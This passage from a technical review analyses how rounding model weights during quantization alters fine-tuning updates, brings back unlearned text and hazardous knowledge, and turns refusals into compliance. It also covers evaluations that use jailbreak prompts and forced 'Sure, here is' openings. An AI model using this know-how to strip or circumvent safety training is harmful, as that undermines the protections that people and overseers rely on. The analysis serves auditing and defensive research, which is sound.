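The thresholds of 12.5 and 0.78 are also misleading, because a tiny change can move a weight across the edge of its rounding interval if it is already close. For example, ten weights at 4.5, 4.6 and so on up to 5.4 all round to 5 (halves round up). If training adds 0.3 to each, seven still round to 5, but the three that started at 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 now round to 6. The stored values rise by 3 in total, an average of 0.3 per weight, which is the amount training added.

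The same holds in general. Suppose training changes a weight by $d$, less than one step $s$, and the original weight was equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval. The stored value then moves a full step with probability $|d|/s$ and otherwise stays put, so its average movement is

$$\frac{|d|}{s} \times s = |d|$$

in the direction of the update. If $d$ is 7% of a step, 93% of the weights keep their old stored value and the other 7% move about fourteen times too far. Almost all the weights look untouched, but the update survives on average.

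The update does become very noisy, though. Relative to the original 16-bit weight $w$, the stored update is

$$Q(w + d) - w = d + E$$

where $E$ is the rounding error, with variance $s^2/12$ and no relation to $d$. Across many weights with a typical update of size $d$, the cosine similarity between the intended update and the stored one is

$$\cos = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + s^2/12}}$$

For an update of 7% of a step this comes to $0.07/\sqrt{0.0049 + 0.0833} \approx 0.24$. A different measure, the projection, asks how much of the intended update remains along its own direction:

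$$\frac{\langle d + E,\ d \rangle}{\langle d,\ d \rangle} \approx 1$$

The projection stays near 1 because the products of $E$ and $d$ are positive as often as negative and cancel over billions of weights. The same file therefore has a low cosine and a high projection.

Two findings that seem to contradict each other use these two different measures. Yu and colleagues found cosines of 0.239 and 0.261 between intended and stored updates after standard FP8 rounding, and took this to mean that the training signal was badly damaged. Masud and Shefa reported that more than 99% of their students' fine-tuning delta survived 4-bit rounding (99.8% for HQQ and 99.4% for NF4), but these figures are projections. They rounded both the student and the base model and compared the results, but the averaging works the same way. Rounding should produce a projection near 1 for almost any update, so such a projection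 is weak evidence that a trait survives rounding.

The cosine for Masud and Shefa's students would be far lower than Tencent's. Their delta had a length of 5.67 across roughly 6.5 billion weights, so a typical weight changed by about 0.00007. If the rounding step is 0.01, that change is 0.7% of a step, and the formula gives a cosine of about 0.02.

Masud and Shefa's data allow a rough check of that estimate. If two models differ by small updates, their rounding errors should have a cosine similarity of about $1 - 6|d|/s$, because the errors differ only where a weight crosses into another rounding interval. Masud and Shefa measured 0.96 between student and base under NF4, which again implies updates of 0.7% of a step. They measured 0.88 under HQQ, which implies 2%, but HQQ also fits its grid to each model separately, which adds to the difference between the errors.

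Yet HQQ increased these students' preference for pandas, even though the rounding error in each weight was some forty times larger than the update. This is possible because a layer sums over thousands of weights, and the coordinated changes from fine-tuning add up while the rounding errors largely cancel. For example, suppose a 4096 by 4096 layer has a rank-1 update and receives an input of length one along the direction to which the update responds. The update changes the layer's output by $4096\,d$, and the rounding error changes it by about $\sqrt{4096} \times 0.29\,s \approx 18.5\,s$. If $d$ is 0.7% of the step $s$, the update contributes about $29\,s$, which is more than the rounding error. This is the most favourable case, and an update spread over many directions would do worse. But it shows why an auditor can't tell from the share of unchanged weights or the cosine whether a trained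 behaviour has gone.

### When the starting weights already sit on the grid

The averaging fails if the original weights are not spread across their intervals. If every original weight already equals a grid value, each is in the middle of its interval, so any update under half a step disappears and the average stored change is zero instead of $d$. Tencent's example works because 5.0 is already a whole number.

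Rounding can erase updates even on the much finer bf16 grid. A weight that moves by less than half a bf16 step goes back to its old value when the program saves the file, which probably explains why 83% of the weights in Mishra and Mehreen's unlearned model were unchanged at 16 bits.

For low-precision formats, this case arises when a developer releases a model in 8 or 4 bits and someone fine-tunes it and converts it back. In Tencent's experiment, Yu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in FP8. They first converted it to bf16, a finer format, which left the weights at or very near their FP8 values. They then fine-tuned the model on a small set of dialogues in a distinctive style and rounded it to FP8 again. Neighbouring FP8 values differ by about 6 to 12% of the weight's size, which is large compared with the changes light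 fine-tuning makes.

Standard FP8 rounding sets the scale from the largest weight in each block or channel. A search also tried 15 multiples of that scale in each layer and kept the one that gave the smallest rounding error. The results were scored from 0 to 2 for the trained style and for general ability.

The third approach was the paper's own method, Delta-Aware Quantization (DAQ). It runs the same search but keeps the scale that best preserves the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. It measures this either by the share of weights whose stored change has the right sign or by the cosine similarity between the stored and original changes. DAQ needs the base and fine-tuned weights but no sample text. The table gives the lowest style score from the error-minimising search and the highest from DAQ's sign-based search.

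| Version | Length of rounding error | Cosine | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, bf16 | | | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, bf16 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Standard FP8, by block | 48,641 | 0.239 | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Standard FP8, by channel | 51,790 | 0.261 | 1.323 | 1.501 |
| Smallest error, by block | 28,634 | 0.235 | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| Smallest error, by channel | 33,460 | 0.223 | 0.440 | 1.493 |
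| DAQ (sign), by block | 66,939 | 0.363 | 1.718 | 1.380 |
| DAQ (sign), by channel | 66,691 | 0.361 | 1.761 | 1.438 |

The cosines of the standard builds match what rounding noise would produce for an update 7 or 8% the size of a rounding step, so on their own they are not evidence of erasure. The error-minimising search is more informative because it nearly eliminated the style while reducing the error.

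When the search was done by block, the rounding error fell by 41%, though the scale changed by at most about 11%. This is odd because the gaps in a floating-point format grow in proportion to the weights, so a small change of scale should make little difference to the total error unless the weights already lie close to a particular grid and the search lands on it. The cosine should also have risen from 0.239 to about 0.39 if the smaller error were still unrelated to the update. It stayed at 0.235, so the remaining error must point partly against the update. Both results would make sense if the search was recovering DeepSeek's original grid and returning weights to their values before fine-tuning. The style score of 0.260, just above the base model's 0.215, is also consistent with this.

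The standard builds lost less of the style gain, 42% with block scales and 26% with channel scales. Their scales depend on the largest weight after fine-tuning and on how the tool groups the weights, so they may differ from the released scales. A single scale for a whole channel should match the released scales least closely, and the channel builds did keep more of the style in both cases.

Yu and colleagues argue more broadly that ordinary quantization is biased towards the large structure inherited from the base model and smooths away the small changes from fine-tuning as if they were noise. By the derivation above, plain rounding has this bias when the base weights are on the grid, but not when they are spread across their intervals. Repeating the experiment with a base model released in bf16 would show which account is right. If the starting grid is the cause, the error-minimising search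 should no longer bring back the base model's style.

DAQ seems to work in this setting. It restored the style completely while making the rounding error about a third larger, which is good evidence that minimizing that error can be the wrong goal. FP8 versions of two standard methods, SmoothQuant and AWQ, did less well, with style scores of 1.378 and 1.399. The study covers one model and one toy dataset, and Yu and colleagues list 4-bit and 3-bit formats as future work.

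### Why forgetting might be fragile

The models in the unlearning experiments began as ordinary 16-bit models, so their updates should have survived 4-bit rounding on average, yet rounding brought back the unlearned text. The size of the update doesn't explain this either. The unlearning update that Mishra and Mehreen measured was 0.00003 per weight, about half the size of the update that taught Masud and Shefa's student models to like pandas. The panda update kept its effect under HQQ, but after the unlearning update, 4-bit rounding raised recall of the news articles from 0 to 24, compared with 36 for the original model at 4 bits.

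An alternative explanation is that the update survives rounding but no longer works. Unlearning may leave the knowledge in place and suppress it through an adjustment that works only with the exact 16-bit weights. Any large enough change to the weights would then break the suppression, and the model would produce the unlearned text again.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. On the news articles, their unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions, the loss that measures forgetting worsened much faster than the loss on the text to be kept. Random directions are unrelated to the path back to the original model, so this sensitivity can't come from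 weights returning to their old values.

Evidence on the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, supports the same conclusion. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the widely used Adam with cruder optimizers, some of which use only the sign of each gradient. At full precision, models trained with the sign-based version of Adam forgot about as well as those trained with Adam itself, but their forgetting held up better under 4-bit GPTQ. Models trained with an optimizer that estimates gradients from random trial steps forgot less at first, but most of their forgetting survived. They also resisted 100 steps of retraining on the forgotten text, which suggests that they tolerate weight changes in general. However, a cruder optimizer may also move the weights further, in which case the erasure account would predict the same result for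 rounding.

A third experiment separates the two explanations better. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) used a LoRA adapter to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget facts about invented authors, then simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter alone. The adapter contains only the update, and its largest entries set the rounding step, so rounding can't erase the whole update. The erasure account therefore predicts that the facts would stay forgotten, but in the model trained with gradient ascent, rounding raised accuracy on them from 2.8% to 26.2% and hardly changed accuracy on other facts. When Khan and Sohel instead merged the adapter into the model and rounded everything to NF4, the forgotten answers did not return, although the erasure account predicts that they would.

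The 8-bit results are less trustworthy. Accuracy on the facts the models were meant to forget is exactly zero for every existing method tested, including some that had failed to unlearn and still scored around 60% at 16 bits. Rounding to 8 bits is very unlikely to have made those models forget, so the evaluation was probably faulty.

The return of forgotten text is also less regular than the first results suggested. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, repeat the same-interval argument, but their own results don't bear it out. They used gradient ascent with the prediction penalty on the Harry Potter novels, as Zhang and colleagues had, though with Llama-2-7B as the starting model. Recall was 0.00 at full precision and 0.00 at 4 bits, where the 4-bit original scored 94.78. Knowledge of the books fell from 34.62 to 23.64,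 and kept knowledge fell from 62.14 to 44.13. Rounding damaged this model without restoring anything. (Their news models had barely forgotten the articles in the first place, so they can't test the claim.)

With LoRA, trained at a higher learning rate and merged before rounding, the same method on the novels kept both recall and knowledge of the books near zero at 4 bits. It also preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, scoring 50.30 instead of 44.13. That score is an improvement, but LoRA can't have stopped the removed text from returning here, because the text had not returned without LoRA either.

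Newer unlearning methods mostly hold up as well:

- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised recall of the news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and left recall of the novels at 0.9.
- *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though general ability suffered somewhat at 4.
- *RepSelect* (2026) tests hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, where rounding restored at most 0.1 points of answer probability under its own method. For every method it compares, retraining on related documents was at least as effective as rounding at bringing the knowledge back.

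Attempts to repair the older methods don't settle the cause. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. With gradient ascent and the prediction penalty, recall of the novels at 4 bits fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but kept knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding during unlearning in the rows that held roughly the most sensitive 0.1% of the weights, which brought the same recall score down to 6.2. Larger updates cross more interval edges, but they may also suppress the text more thoroughly, so either account could explain these improvements. Mishra and Mehreen added a penalty meant to push updates across the edges, but it didn't help at 4 bits. Recall of the news articles was 24.4 without the penalty. With it, recall was about the same in two of the ten settings they tried and between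 30 and 37 in the other eight, close to the 4-bit original's 36.

Two experiments that need little compute could show why unlearned text returns after 4-bit rounding. The first shuffles the 4-bit rounding error, as Kaya did, and adds it to an unlearned model in 16-bit weights. A shuffled error can't restore the original model, so if the text returns, the forgetting is fragile. The second rounds the original model to 4 bits and then adds the unlearning update at full precision. Rounding can't erase the update in this case, so if the model still produces the text, the update must depend on the exact weights it was trained to modify.

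On balance, I think the changes made by some methods are fragile, but the close match between the 4-bit unlearned models and the 4-bit original still needs an explanation. If suppressed knowledge became visible again, the unlearned models would look much like the original, but it is harder to see why the related knowledge should recover so exactly.

### From forgetting and style to refusal

Neither Tencent's experiment nor the one by Zhang and colleagues measured refusal. They tested a conversational style and the suppression of a particular book, which, like refusal, are added to a model late. But refusal training usually covers many more examples and may change the weights more.

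If rounding erases safety training, compressing any chat model released in 16 bits should push it towards its state before that training, and so towards compliance. Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B did move that way at 4 bits, but his Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way, which a loss of safety training can't explain. Most of the models that Prasad and Pal tested at INT4 also complied no more often than before. Kadadekar's large safety losses fit the prediction better, but his models also came from 16-bit releases, where rounding should preserve the safety update on average.

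The risk is more serious when someone adds safety training to a model released in FP8 or 4 bits and then converts it back to the same format. If the new file uses the old scales, every change smaller than half a rounding step is lost. Tests of general ability may not reveal the loss, since the base model already had that ability. It is easy to check for the loss before any test of refusal by counting how many stored values differ between the new file and the original release.

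## How a rounding error turns a refusal into compliance

On average, rounding doesn't erase safety training from an ordinary 16-bit model, so something else must explain why some 4-bit copies refuse less than their originals and others refuse more. The most likely explanation is that rounding slightly moves every prompt's margin, and the reply changes when the margin crosses zero. Predictions about shift and churn follow from this with a little algebra, and researchers have tested several of them, mostly on decisions simpler than refusal.

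### From the weights to the margin

Let $m$ be a prompt's margin in logits at the point where the reply goes one way or the other, with positive values meaning refusal. To first order, a rounding error $E$ changes the margin by the inner product of $E$ with the margin's gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx \langle \nabla_W m,\ E\rangle = \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial w_i}\,E_i$$

Each term multiplies the error in one weight by the margin's sensitivity to that weight. If the errors are unrelated to the sensitivities, the terms are positive as often as negative and mostly cancel. With $N$ equally important weights, the sum then grows like $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$. For 3 billion weights, the sum is about 55,000 times smaller than if every error pushed the margin the same way. Even a slight alignment weakens this cancellation, and an error with a cosine of only 0.0001 to the margin's gradient would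 move the margin more than five times as far as a typical random error of the same length.

*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) points out that the tool sets the weight errors once and the model then applies them to every input. Each prompt has its own gradient, but the gradients of different harmful prompts probably overlap, since the same parts of the model help to produce each refusal. The shared part of the gradients gives all the prompts a common push, $u$. The parts specific to each prompt scatter the changes around $u$ with a standard deviation of $v$.

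The push $u$ averages to zero over many random errors, but it is usually not zero for a single error. If the gradients have equal lengths and an average pairwise cosine of $c$, random errors produce $u^2$ and $v^2$ in the ratio $c$ to $1-c$. With $c$ = 0.25, the typical push $u$ is a little over half the spread $v$. This agrees with Kaya's experiment, where random errors moved refusal by several points in either direction but the average change was close to zero.

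According to *First-Order Error Matters*, quantization methods that compensate for rounding usually assume that the first-order term in the model's loss is negligible. That is a reasonable starting point, because training has already pushed the gradient of the loss towards zero. But there is no reason to expect training to do the same to the gradient of the refusal margin on each harmful prompt. A small error should therefore reduce likelihood roughly in proportion to its square, but shift refusal in direct proportion to its size. This would explain why Kaya's half-size error produced about half the shift of the full-size error, but only a quarter or less of the likelihood loss.

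### How many refusals flip

If the changes follow a bell curve, a refusal with margin $m$ turns into compliance with probability

$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m+u}{v}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A negative $u$ is a push towards compliance. With $v$ = 0.5 logits, the formula gives:

| Original margin (logits) | Chance of a flip, $u$ = 0 | Chance of a flip, $u$ = -0.3 |
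|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 54% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The effect on the refusal rate depends on how many prompts have margins near zero. Let $p(m)$ be the density of margins across the prompts. If every margin rises by $\delta$, the prompts that start between $-\delta$ and 0 become refusals, and their share is

$$\int_{-\delta}^{0} p(m)\,dm \approx \delta\,p(0) - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,p'(0)$$

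The same expression covers a fall, with $\delta$ negative. Across prompts, $\delta$ has mean $u$ and its square has mean $u^2+v^2$. If the changes don't depend on the original margins, the change in the refusal rate is

$$\Delta R \approx u\,p(0) - \frac{u^2+v^2}{2}\,p'(0)$$

When $u$ is small compared with $v$, the second term is about $(v^2/2)\,p'(0)$. Churn counts crossings in both directions, so it depends on the average size of the changes regardless of sign:

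$$\text{churn} \approx p(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\delta|$$

Suppose $p(0)$ = 0.1, which means that about one prompt in ten lies within half a logit of zero. Take $u$ = -0.3 and $v$ = 0.5, and let the density be flat at zero, so that the second term vanishes. The mean absolute change is 0.47 logits, which gives a churn of about 5%. Just under 4% of prompts switch to compliance and just under 1% switch to refusal, so the refusal rate falls by 3 percentage points. Without the common push ($u$ = 0), the refusal rate would stay the same but churn would still be 4%, so most of the churn comes from the spread.

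Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of $u$, and doubling the errors doubles $u$. The first term therefore predicts the pattern Kaya found with mirrored and scaled errors. The second term doesn't change when the error is mirrored, and it grows with the square of the error. If $p'(0)$ were 0.05 in the example, this term would lower refusal by 0.85 points for both the real error and its mirror image. In total, the real error would then lower refusal by almost 4 points, and its mirror image would raise it by about 2.

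The ratio of shift to churn gives a rough estimate of $u/v$. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused 54 that the original had complied with and complied with 13 that the original had refused. Under the bell-curve model, that implies a push of nearly 0.6 times the spread. For Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, the split of 68 to 33 implies about 0.3. A typical random error would produce pushes of this size if the average cosine between the prompts' gradients were about 0.25 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. Rounding therefore doesn't need to be specially aligned with refusal to cause either shift.

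When $u$ is zero, even the weakest refusal flips less than half the time, so noise alone can't remove more than half of a model's refusals at a single decision. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B in Kadadekar's audit lost nearly three quarters of its refusals, as counted by pattern search. A loss that large requires a strong common push, a reply in which the model has several separate chances to comply, or a fault in how the copy was built, run or scored.

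The same formula can explain why refusal sometimes seems safe and then suddenly fails. *QuantiBias* uses a version with $u$ = 0, in which each bit removed roughly doubles the spread. If a refusal has a margin of 2 logits and the spread is 0.5 at 4 bits, the chance of a flip is 0.003%. At 3 bits the step is 15/7 times as long, so the chance rises to 3%. At 2 bits it would be 21%, if the formula still held. *QuantiBias* argues that refusals of overtly harmful requests have wide margins because alignment training reinforces them directly, while bias in open-ended writing has narrower margins and worsens first. This argument is consistent with Agnihotri and colleagues' finding that morally grey requests are more sensitive to rounding than flagrant ones.

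### Reward models as a test

Reward models offer a cleaner test than chat models because each decision only compares two scores, with no text generated afterwards. The margin is the score of the better reply minus the score of the worse one. Shewale and colleagues tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and most of their measurements come from one group of six, each compressed to 4 bits in several ways. They set $u$ to zero and calculated the spread, which they call $\sigma$, from the observed changes in margin. To test the formula, they measured $\sigma$ on half the comparisons and used it to predict flips in the other half.

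Between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had original margins smaller than $2\sigma$. The formula predicts about 98% if margins are spread evenly near zero, so the flips occurred at roughly the margins it predicts. In the worst case, though, 11.1% of the flips had margins of at least $2\sigma$, compared with a predicted share of about 2%.

The formula also predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, typically by 20 to 45%. Shewale and colleagues don't explain why, but it is probably because rounding changes a few margins by far more than the rest. Those large changes inflate the standard deviation more than they inflate the mean absolute change, which is what churn depends on. If the changes followed a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the bell-curve formula would overpredict churn by about 25%. Heavy tails would also produce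 more flips beyond $2\sigma$.

The formula did worse for language models that judge pairs of replies by choosing "A" or "B". It predicted too few flips in two of six settings. For Qwen2.5-3B with plain 4-bit rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would change, but 37.6% did. Some flips happened at three to five times $\sigma$, where almost none would occur under a bell curve. The formula is a small-error approximation, so it shouldn't be expected to hold when 37.6% of verdicts change, which is closer to the 50% expected from coin tosses than to zero.

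As the account predicts, rounding flipped fewer decisions in larger models, because fewer of their margins were close enough to zero. In the Qwen3 reward models under NF4, $\sigma$ fell from 0.34 of the spread of the margins at 0.6 billion weights to 0.10 at 8 billion. The share of decisions with margins below $2\sigma$ fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, and the flip rate from 6.8% to 1.2%.

The direction of the changes tests the second term in the refusal formula. A common push towards better or worse answers seems unlikely in a reward model, so $u$ should be small. But these models are right about nine times in ten, and more of their margins probably lie just above zero than just below it. Any disturbance should then lower accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell in all 24 combinations of six models and four methods, by between 0.03 and 5.5 points. With the smallest model under NF4, about 5% of the right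 decisions and 19% of the wrong ones flipped, but there were so many more right decisions that 133 went from right to wrong and only 71 from wrong to right.

A model that refuses nearly every harmful prompt is in a similar position. Most builds of it are likely to refuse slightly less often, even when their errors have no common direction. This may explain part of the lopsidedness in Kadadekar's audit, but not the largest drops in refusal.

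### Token changes and divergence

The churn formula also works for ordinary text. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio counted how often the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. The theoretical flip rate is

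$$\text{flips} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|}{2}$$

where $g$ is the lead of the top token over the runner-up and $\rho(0)$ is the density of such leads at zero. This is the churn formula in another form. A lead is never negative, so only a downward change can flip it, which gives the factor of one half. The refusal margin can have either sign, and folding its density at zero gives $\rho(0) = 2p(0)$.

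Felicio found that the flip rate nearly equals the total variation between the two models' predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token probabilities. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

Many quantization reports instead give KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions has moved from another. KL grows with the square of a small error, while flips grow in proportion to the error. Flips therefore rise roughly as the square root of KL, so a file with a quarter of another's KL still changes about half as many tokens. The conversion factor also varies about fourfold between models and kinds of text. At a KL of 0.1 nats per token, multiplying the square root of KL by Felicio's factors of 0.13 to 0.565 gives 4 to 18% of tokens changed.

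Near the tipping point, compression lowered the leading token's margin in a median of 50.4% of cases across 372 copies, so it had no consistent direction on ordinary text. Most compression methods also changed margins almost exactly as much as random noise with the same KL. Compression could still shift refusals in a consistent direction, because they make up so little of ordinary text that an average over all tokens would hide the shift. Felicio's results suggest that the size of an error is enough to predict churn, even if the error's pattern determines the direction of a shift in refusal.

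*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) shows how churn grows with the step size. Its model, an encoder with 421 million weights, reads a question and picks one of several named options without writing any text. Rounding the weights in groups of 32 changed 1.5% of 1,494 decisions at 6 bits, 2.9% at 5 bits and 5.5% at 4 bits. Each bit removed nearly doubled the churn, as expected when the step doubles. With one scale per channel, going from 8 bits to 4 made the step 17 times as large and raised the churn about 20-fold, from 0.47% to 9.6%.

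The original margins alone predicted well which items would flip at 4 bits, with an AUROC of 0.91. Churn was also higher where the model was less sure of its answers. The same kind of 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on questions like those the model had trained on, but 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where its accuracy was near chance. By analogy, an audit that uses plainly worded harmful requests could find little churn in a model that changes many of its answers to unusual jailbreaks.

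### Shrinking margins and weak refusals

Some researchers describe the effect of rounding as a shrinkage of margins instead of random noise. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. As Kaya and Khan and Tiwari summarise that work, quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly, and some kinds of decision suffer more than others. A linear change has the form

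$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

where $c$, usually below one, is here the shrinkage factor, and $b$ is an offset common to all prompts.

Shrinkage alone can't flip a refusal under greedy decoding. If $c$ = 0.8 and $b$ = 0, a margin of 2 becomes 1.6 and the model still refuses. But the smaller margin is easier for other errors to overturn, and it makes compliance more likely when the model samples its tokens. In a two-way choice at temperature 1, the compliant token's probability rises from 11.9% at a margin of 2 to 16.8% at a margin of 1.6. An audit at temperature 0 would miss that increase. The offset $b$ acts like the push $u$ and can flip refusals directly.

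The evidence for shrinkage is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026), which develops a way to compute attention in 4 bits, reports that direct 4-bit quantization narrowed the gap between the top two logits, even on questions that the original and both quantized versions answered correctly. Noise alone would produce some of this narrowing, because the runner-up after rounding is often a logit that the noise raised. Khan and Tiwari tested the linear formula on their encoder and measured values of $c$ between 0.95 and 1.01, so its margins shifted by an offset but hardly shrank. With the fitted formula, they predicted flip rates on new items to within 1.1 points for rounding, but were off by up to 9 points for other kinds of compression, such as deleting layers. Shewale and colleagues found shrinkage in reward models, but allowing for it didn't improve their predictions of flips.

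The closest test on refusal itself is *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* by Razan and Shivam (2026), which compares real 4-bit errors with random weight noise. According to Kaya, the refusals that broke had the smallest first-token margins, as the account predicts. But the noise model predicted too few flips. A common push towards compliance would explain the shortfall. In the table above, a push of 0.3 logits more than triples the flips among refusals with a margin of 1. It would also explain why real errors resemble noise in Felicio's tests on ordinary text but do more damage than noise to refusals. Other explanations are possible, such as an unusually large spread on harmful prompts.

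Measuring $u$ and $v$ directly would separate these explanations. An auditor could record the first-token margin on 400 harmful prompts before and after rounding. If the changes had a spread of 0.5 logits, the standard error of their average would be 0.025 logits, or 0.25 percentage points of refusal when $p(0)$ is 0.1. Counting changed refusals on the same prompts would give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points at 5% churn. Measuring margins is therefore more precise, provided that the first token determines the reply.

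### Inputs that every quantizer damages

The spread $v$ differs between prompts, although the account so far has treated it as constant. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 3-bit and 4-bit quantization reduced the likelihood of each of 10,000 web documents, using four models with 7 to 70 billion weights and four quantization methods. Across 50 pairs of quantized copies, each pair from the same model, the reductions correlated at 0.82 on average. About 675 of the 1,000 documents with the largest reductions under one method were also among the top 1,000 under another, compared with about 100 expected by chance.

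They trace this to the original model, which passes information from layer to layer in a running vector called the residual stream. Documents with small vectors in the later layers were damaged most, with average correlations between vector size and damage of -0.66 to -0.80 for the 3-bit copies. Larger activations should amplify errors in the weights, but a normalization step rescales the vector before the next set of weights uses it. Large vectors owe much of their size to a few outlier entries, which this step scales down. Afterwards, the vectors that started out small are often the larger ones, and they amplify the rounding errors at layer after layer.

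The methods can agree this strongly even if each build has its own effect on refusal, because Chang and colleagues measured lost likelihood, which mainly reflects how strongly an input amplifies errors. The original model can determine which prompts are sensitive, while each build's error determines which way their margins move. Random noise would probably damage many of the same documents, and repeating the comparison with noise would test this explanation. The documents were web text, so we also don't know whether harmful requests are among the sensitive inputs.

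*SPEAR* (2026) reports similar variation in the internal activations of three Llama models under three quantizers. On at least a quarter of output tokens, cosine similarity fell by over 0.2 more for the worst-affected of nine inputs than for the least affected. This uneven sensitivity could plausibly explain the heavy tails in the reward-model data. It also means that a wide margin does not guarantee that the model will still refuse a prompt that strongly amplifies errors.

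When a decision flips, the new choice is usually one the original model nearly made. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied quantized models acting as agents that call software tools. Their failures correlated at 0.97 with the originals' failures, and only 0.18% were new. One model, Gemma-4, already tended to invent plausible tools that didn't exist, and quantization made it do so more often. If refusal works the same way, the prompts most at risk are those the original sometimes complies with when sampled repeatedly. An auditor could find many of these prompts without a quantized copy.

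### Long replies and 2-bit models

The margin model describes one decision, but a reply contains hundreds. For some shifts, the opening seems to be the decision that matters. When Kaya reran the jailbreak prompts with every reply forced to begin "Sure, here is", the 4-bit Llama's 10.3-point drop in compliance shrank to 1.3 points, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-3B's shift appeared after eight compliant tokens were already in place, so explaining it requires a different margin, between continuing to comply and switching to a refusal. That choice can come up at many points in the reply.

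Churn in full replies doesn't follow the formula. An 8-bit step is a seventeenth as long as a 4-bit one, so the formula predicts about a seventeenth as much churn, but Kaya's 8-bit copies changed roughly half as many labels as his 4-bit ones. Near-ties are so common in a long reply that even a tiny error changes some token, and the label can then change for reasons unrelated to the original refusal margin. The shifts fit the formula better, since it predicts changes of well under one point at 8 bits and Kaya found none that differed clearly from zero. Felicio limits the theory to single tokens and doesn't cover whole answers.

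At 2 bits the linear approximation fails. Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts, such as the capital of a country, at full precision and after GPTQ quantization. When the 4-bit copy got a fact wrong, the right answer usually stayed among its top few candidates. In the 2-bit copy, the right answer ranked in the thousands, and the model produced common words such as "the".

The internal measurements suggest that the model fails differently at 4 bits and at 2 bits. In the feed-forward layers, the sign of a "gate" value determines whether a neuron is active or suppressed. At 2 bits, over 30% of the gates had the wrong sign at the token where the model looks up the fact, and the set of most active neurons hardly overlapped with the original's. The layers' output had almost no similarity to the original output, whereas at 4 bits the cosine similarity was about 0.8. The errors'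 overlap with the main directions of the original signal rose from about 0.3 at 4 bits, which is closer to random noise, to about 0.8 at 2 bits.

Zhou and colleagues then copied activations from the full-precision model into the quantized models at that same token. This restored many of the 4-bit model's answers, so the rest of its computation still worked. It did not help the 2-bit model, whose later layers couldn't use even a correct input. Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit failure signal degradation and the 2-bit failure computation collapse.

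The margin model applies only while the computation is roughly intact and a refusing token still competes with a compliant one. Felicio found that 94 to 100% of top tokens changed at 2 bits, so almost nothing of the original competition remains. A collapsed model may comply, refuse or produce nonsense, and the original margins no longer predict which. For example, in key-value cache tests by Xu and colleagues, Yi-1.5-9B at 2 bits complied with more harmful requests but also refused far more harmless ones. A general shift towards either compliance or refusal can't explain both changes.

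## Calibration, social bias and other value-relevant behaviour

The margin account applies to more than refusal. Rounding should change any decision that the original model made by a narrow margin, including how confident it is in an answer, whether it relies on a stereotype and whether it accepts a false statement. Researchers have studied these behaviours mostly with multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but unlike ordinary use.

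### Confidence and calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. An auditor sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

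Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 50 answers and gets 40 of them right (80%). It is 70% confident in 30 and gets 21 right (70%), and 50% confident in 20 and gets 12 right (60%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 points. Overconfidence in the first bin and underconfidence in the last both count as error. A quantized copy that got a different 40 of the first 50 answers right would have the same ECE, so ECE can't detect churn, meaning changes in which answers are right.

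Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, applied 4-bit GPTQ to older base models from four families and tested them on six commonsense benchmarks. Calibration worsened most clearly in LLaMA-7B, whose error on a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage rose by about 4 points from an already poor 37.8. Other results were mixed. On yes-or-no questions, calibration error fell by about 3 points in the smallest BLOOM and OPT models.

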